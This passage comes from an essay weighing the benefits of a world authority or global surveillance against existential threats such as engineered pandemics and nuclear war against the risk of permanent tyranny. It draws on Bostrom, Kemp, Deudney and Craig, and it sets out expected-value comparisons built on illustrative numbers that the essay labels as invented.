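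A 5 percent risk of tyranny over a thousand years, spread evenly, is about half a percent per century. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years: 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 0.1 percent from nuclear war. On those figures, tyranny would be the greater threat only if unification made it many times more likely. But Caplan doesn't accept them, and nuclear war is the only one of these dangers that gives him pause.

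According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Ord counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe too. The career guide *Stable totalitarianism* ranks it below the most urgent problems because it would require several unlikely steps. A regime would have to dominate much of the world and then secure its rule. If a world government existed, though, a totalitarian movement could skip the conquest and try to take over from within. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* emphasises that people harmed by a world government would have nowhere to go.

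The political scientist Daniel Deudney objects to a powerful world state for a similar reason. In his view, as Craig summarises it in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, governments exist to protect people from violent death, which can come from their own state as well as from war. If a world state turned on its citizens, it would have replaced one threat to their lives with another that they couldn't escape.

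Bostrom accepts much of this. He says his argument gives one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but leaves open whether that reason outweighs other considerations. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that a powerful global government would probably increase existential risk overall. When a commenter objected that Bostrom had never claimed otherwise, the author conceded that some of the essay's wording was sloppy but still rejected Bostrom's narrower claim.

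Bostrom's best reply is that if a crisis is likely to produce a rushed and brutal surveillance system anyway, building a careful one in calmer times might lower the risk of tyranny by making the rushed one unnecessary. This is plausible only if the careful system would be enough to handle the crisis. In a severe crisis, frightened leaders might remove its safeguards.

### Governments that suppress their own public

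In *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, uses that term for governments' habit of strengthening those at the top in an emergency and restricting everyone else. He thinks people should worry more about leaders panicking than about the public panicking. Disaster researchers have found that the public rarely panics and that people usually help one another. Leaders often expect panic anyway, and they may overreact, sometimes because of that fear.

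In 2020, 124 countries declared a state of emergency over COVID-19, and 32 used soldiers or military orders to enforce their rules. Kemp cites a review of 20 kinds of response that ranked police and army action, surveillance and the activation of emergency measures among the seven least effective. He credits lockdowns with saving millions of lives, but he worries that suppression can stop governments from learning what is happening. China lost time early in the pandemic by silencing people who reported the outbreak, while Taiwan acted early after a health official noticed a popular post about the virus on a discussion board.

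This evidence is strongest for disasters in which millions of people have to cooperate. It is weaker for Bostrom's worst case, in which a few people try to kill everyone and the kindness of the rest doesn't stop them. Even in that case, police would depend on neighbours and colleagues to report what they saw, and people who feared the police might keep quiet.

Kemp's most encouraging example is ancient Rome. When the Republic faced a particular danger, such as an approaching army, the Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months. The Senate kept control of the budget, and dictators were under heavy social pressure to finish the task and retire. Rome did this 95 times over 300 years with little abuse, although misuse of the office later helped to end the Republic. A system of strong but temporary authority can therefore work for a long time. But an invasion eventually ends, and a recipe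 for an extinction-level virus would still be just as dangerous after six months.

Kemp would like a jury of citizens to decide on emergency measures quickly. This could work if the jurors had weeks to deliberate and the facts were public, but it would be much harder if they had to study a weapon that became more dangerous as more people understood it.

### False alarms, wrong remedies and invented emergencies

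A strategy that responds to rare dangers will often respond to false alarms. Suppose governments grant emergency powers over five separate alarms, and each grant carries a 5 percent chance of permanent misrule. The chance that at least one grant leads to permanent misrule is about 23 percent. Granting these powers could therefore be a reckless policy over a century, even if it seems prudent for any single warning.

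Caplan favours patience because few past problems turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed at the time. But people survived all of those problems, so past experience can't show that patience would be safe against a threat nobody would survive.

A central authority may also choose the wrong remedy and forbid the experiments that would reveal its mistake, as Bostrom acknowledges. If ten countries each try a different way of making a vaccine, and each way has an independent 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 97 percent, compared with 30 percent if an authority imposes a single method. But variety is dangerous when one failure is enough to cause disaster. If each of the ten countries has a 95 percent chance of keeping its most dangerous laboratory secure, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60 percent. The case for common rules on laboratory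 safety is therefore much stronger than the case for central control of vaccine research.

Some leaders will invent or exaggerate an emergency. Hitler ruled under emergency decrees for all twelve years of his dictatorship. An existential threat would be an even more convenient pretext than the natural disasters that Bjørnskov and Voigt studied, because leaders could use it to justify almost any measure and nobody could compare it with an earlier case.

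Honest leaders could have trouble proving they weren't doing this. If publishing the evidence would teach people how to build the weapon, the public would have to trust officials who were demanding new powers on secret grounds. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb, despite a legal challenge from the government. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that letting a few experts declare subjects off limits helped the nuclear establishment avoid scrutiny.

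Many people are already inclined to believe that leaders fabricate global threats to justify seizing power, according to the European Leadership Network's handbook *How to save the world*. Some will therefore resist a necessary measure, and using force against them will seem to confirm their suspicion. Letting scientists from rival countries examine the secret evidence of the threat might help, since they have little reason to support one another's governments.

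### Coercing holdouts

In Bostrom's example of a virus that one person could use to kill billions, a single state that failed to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone. He compares such a state to one that shelters pirates and terrorists. The comparison would apply even to a peaceful, otherwise well-governed democracy that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected privacy.

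Manfred Kohler, the founder of the Regulatory Institute, has proposed a legal way to put pressure on holdouts. In The Regulatory Review's *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, he describes a treaty under which a qualified majority of members or experts could identify an urgent existential risk. Members could then take any necessary lawful action to compel another signatory to address it. He also wants governments to add a clause to their other agreements, on any subject, that lets them suspend their obligations to a country that fails to act. If a country rejected the clause, the others would replace the agreement with one that excluded that country.

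A large economy could start adding this clause on its own, and the trade penalty would be ready before a crisis. But the economies most able to use the clause are also the hardest to punish with it. A powerful country could cut off a weak one over a doubtful risk, while a powerful country with the world's most dangerous laboratory might accept the loss of trade.

Pressure on a nuclear power could lead to war. Craig argues that a world government without a monopoly on war-making weapons couldn't make the existing powers obey, and would eventually come into conflict with one of them. Bostrom also warns against trying to create a singleton by force while its opponents are still strong. After the Baruch Plan failed, some Americans were willing to risk such a war.

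Calculations about humanity's long-term future can make a war of this kind look acceptable. Ord estimates the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5 percent and the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1 percent, which implies that roughly one such war in fifty would permanently ruin humanity's future. Suppose that bombing a holdout's laboratory would remove a 1 percent chance of extinction but carry a 10 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war. The possible war would add only 0.2 percentage points of existential risk, so the attack would reduce the total by 0.8 points. But if the war would kill five billion people, the attack would kill 500 million people on average and save about 80 million. A leader who counted only the distant future might order it, even though almost everyone alive would have good reason to object.

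### An expected-value comparison

Invented numbers can illustrate what the disagreement depends on. Let 100 points stand for the full value of humanity's future. Suppose a threat has a 10 percent chance of destroying all of it, and a world authority would cut that chance to 7 percent. The authority saves 3 points on average. Suppose it also creates a 10 percent chance of permanent misrule that destroys half of the future's value. That is an expected loss of 5 points, so the authority does more harm than good. A working sunset clause that halved the chance of misrule would reduce the expected loss to 2.5 points, and the authority would then do more good than harm.

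In general, the authority is worth having only if

t × c > m × v

where t is the chance of catastrophe, c is the fraction of that chance the authority removes, m is the chance of misrule it adds and v is the share of future value that misrule destroys. With the numbers above, m has to be below 6 percent.

The verdict depends heavily on whether the sunset clause works. If there is only an even chance that it will, the chance of misrule falls to 7.5 percent, which is still a loss of 3.75 points. The clause needs more than an 80 percent chance of working, and that is demanding because international bodies have often renewed or replaced their emergency powers. An end date could also weaken the protection. If the chance of misrule is 5 percent, the authority has to cut the threat by more than 25 percent to be worthwhile, and it may not do so if it closes while the danger remains.

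All four inputs are open to dispute. Shulman and Thornley collect estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and one that covers a single type of crisis runs from 0.02 to 0.5 percent, a 25-fold range. If the threat in the example were 5 percent instead of 10, the authority would reduce it by only 1.5 percentage points and wouldn't be justified even with a working sunset clause. Nobody has measured how much a world authority would reduce an existential threat, because no such authority has existed.

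Only the chance of misrule that the authority adds should count against it. If a badly designed emergency regime would otherwise bring a 4 percent chance of permanent misrule, an authority that prevented it but carried a 10 percent chance itself would add only 6 percentage points. It would then break even without a sunset clause. Bostrom's point about building institutions in calm times could therefore matter a great deal, but so could the fear that emergency powers make existing governments worse.

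The loss from misrule depends mostly on whether it could ever end. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a million years, a tyranny of one thousand years would take up 0.1 percent of that time. A tyranny that nobody could overthrow might destroy nearly all of the future's value, and if it caused enough suffering, some people would consider it worse than extinction. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future should therefore worry more about whether later generations could remove an emergency authority than about how harsh it is.

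### Shared power, narrow authority and early action

Deudney instead proposes a world order in which several institutions limit one another and states accept binding arms control. He thinks this is possible because a world government would have no foreign enemies, and so wouldn't need the armies and central command that make national governments dangerous. Deudney later feared tyranny on Earth and in space, but Crawford argues in *Brightening the Skies* that people may be able to reduce these risks too. The chapter opens with Alexander Hamilton's 1788 advice not to design constitutions around present needs alone, which is hard to follow in an emergency.

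Craig doubts that nuclear powers would accept Deudney's plan. He thinks it would amount to an American-led order, which illiberal states would reject now as they did in the Cold War. In 1946 the American military chiefs thought even a 99 percent guarantee against Soviet cheating wasn't good enough. Craig concludes that only a world state with a monopoly on war-making weapons could solve the nuclear problem for good. His solution faces much the same obstacle as Deudney's, since he accepts that states won't join a world state that a single country dominates.

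Mutual checks could still make a smaller system safer. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that it works only if several independent parties agree. If five parties each had a 20 percent chance of approving an abuse, all five would approve it about 0.03 percent of the time. If a panic raised each party's chance to 80 percent, all five would approve it about a third of the time. The checks could also block a necessary measure. If each party had a 90 percent chance of agreeing to it before the deadline, all five would do so only 59 percent of the time.

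An authority over one technology is less ambitious. Bostrom recommends starting with partial solutions. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines. Governments could also track key equipment and check the backgrounds of people who work in the most dangerous laboratories. An agency limited to these tasks would have no army and no power to tax, so its members could probably close it. Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may work only for a time.

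Shulman and Thornley want governments to apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs with its benefits to the people affected. They argue that democracies should not base policy on extreme concern for future generations, because that could require huge sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk. They estimate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade. If saving a life is worth $10 million, cutting that risk by a tenth is worth $10,000 per person, or about $3.4 trillion for 340 million people.

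Their estimate relies on Ord's high figures, but the case for spending more doesn't depend on them. If the danger were a hundred times smaller, the same cut would still be worth $34 billion. Caplan, who doubts most of these threats, calculated that even a one-in-a-million lifetime risk to seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion.

The table extends the invented example to compare these policies when the threat is modest and when it is severe.

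| Policy (invented numbers) | Cut in the threat | Added chance of misrule | Net gain if the threat is 10% | Net gain if the threat is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World authority without an end date | 30% | 10% | −2 | +10 |
| World authority with a working sunset clause | 30% | 5% | +0.5 | +12.5 |
| Authority over one technology | 20% | 2% | +1 | +9 |
| Ordinary policy begun early | 15% | 0% | +1.5 | +7.5 |

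The harm from misrule stays the same as the danger grows, but the benefit of strong action increases, so the mildest policy does best against the modest threat and worst against the severe one. Anyone who wants a powerful world authority therefore has a reason to exaggerate the threat.

Ordinary policy takes time to work, and a government with six weeks left can't develop a vaccine or replace unsafe laboratories. Ordinary policy also can't force another country to accept inspectors. But protective equipment and prototype vaccines would still help if a laboratory leaked in a country that had refused inspection, so a government that developed them years earlier would have less need to coerce anyone.
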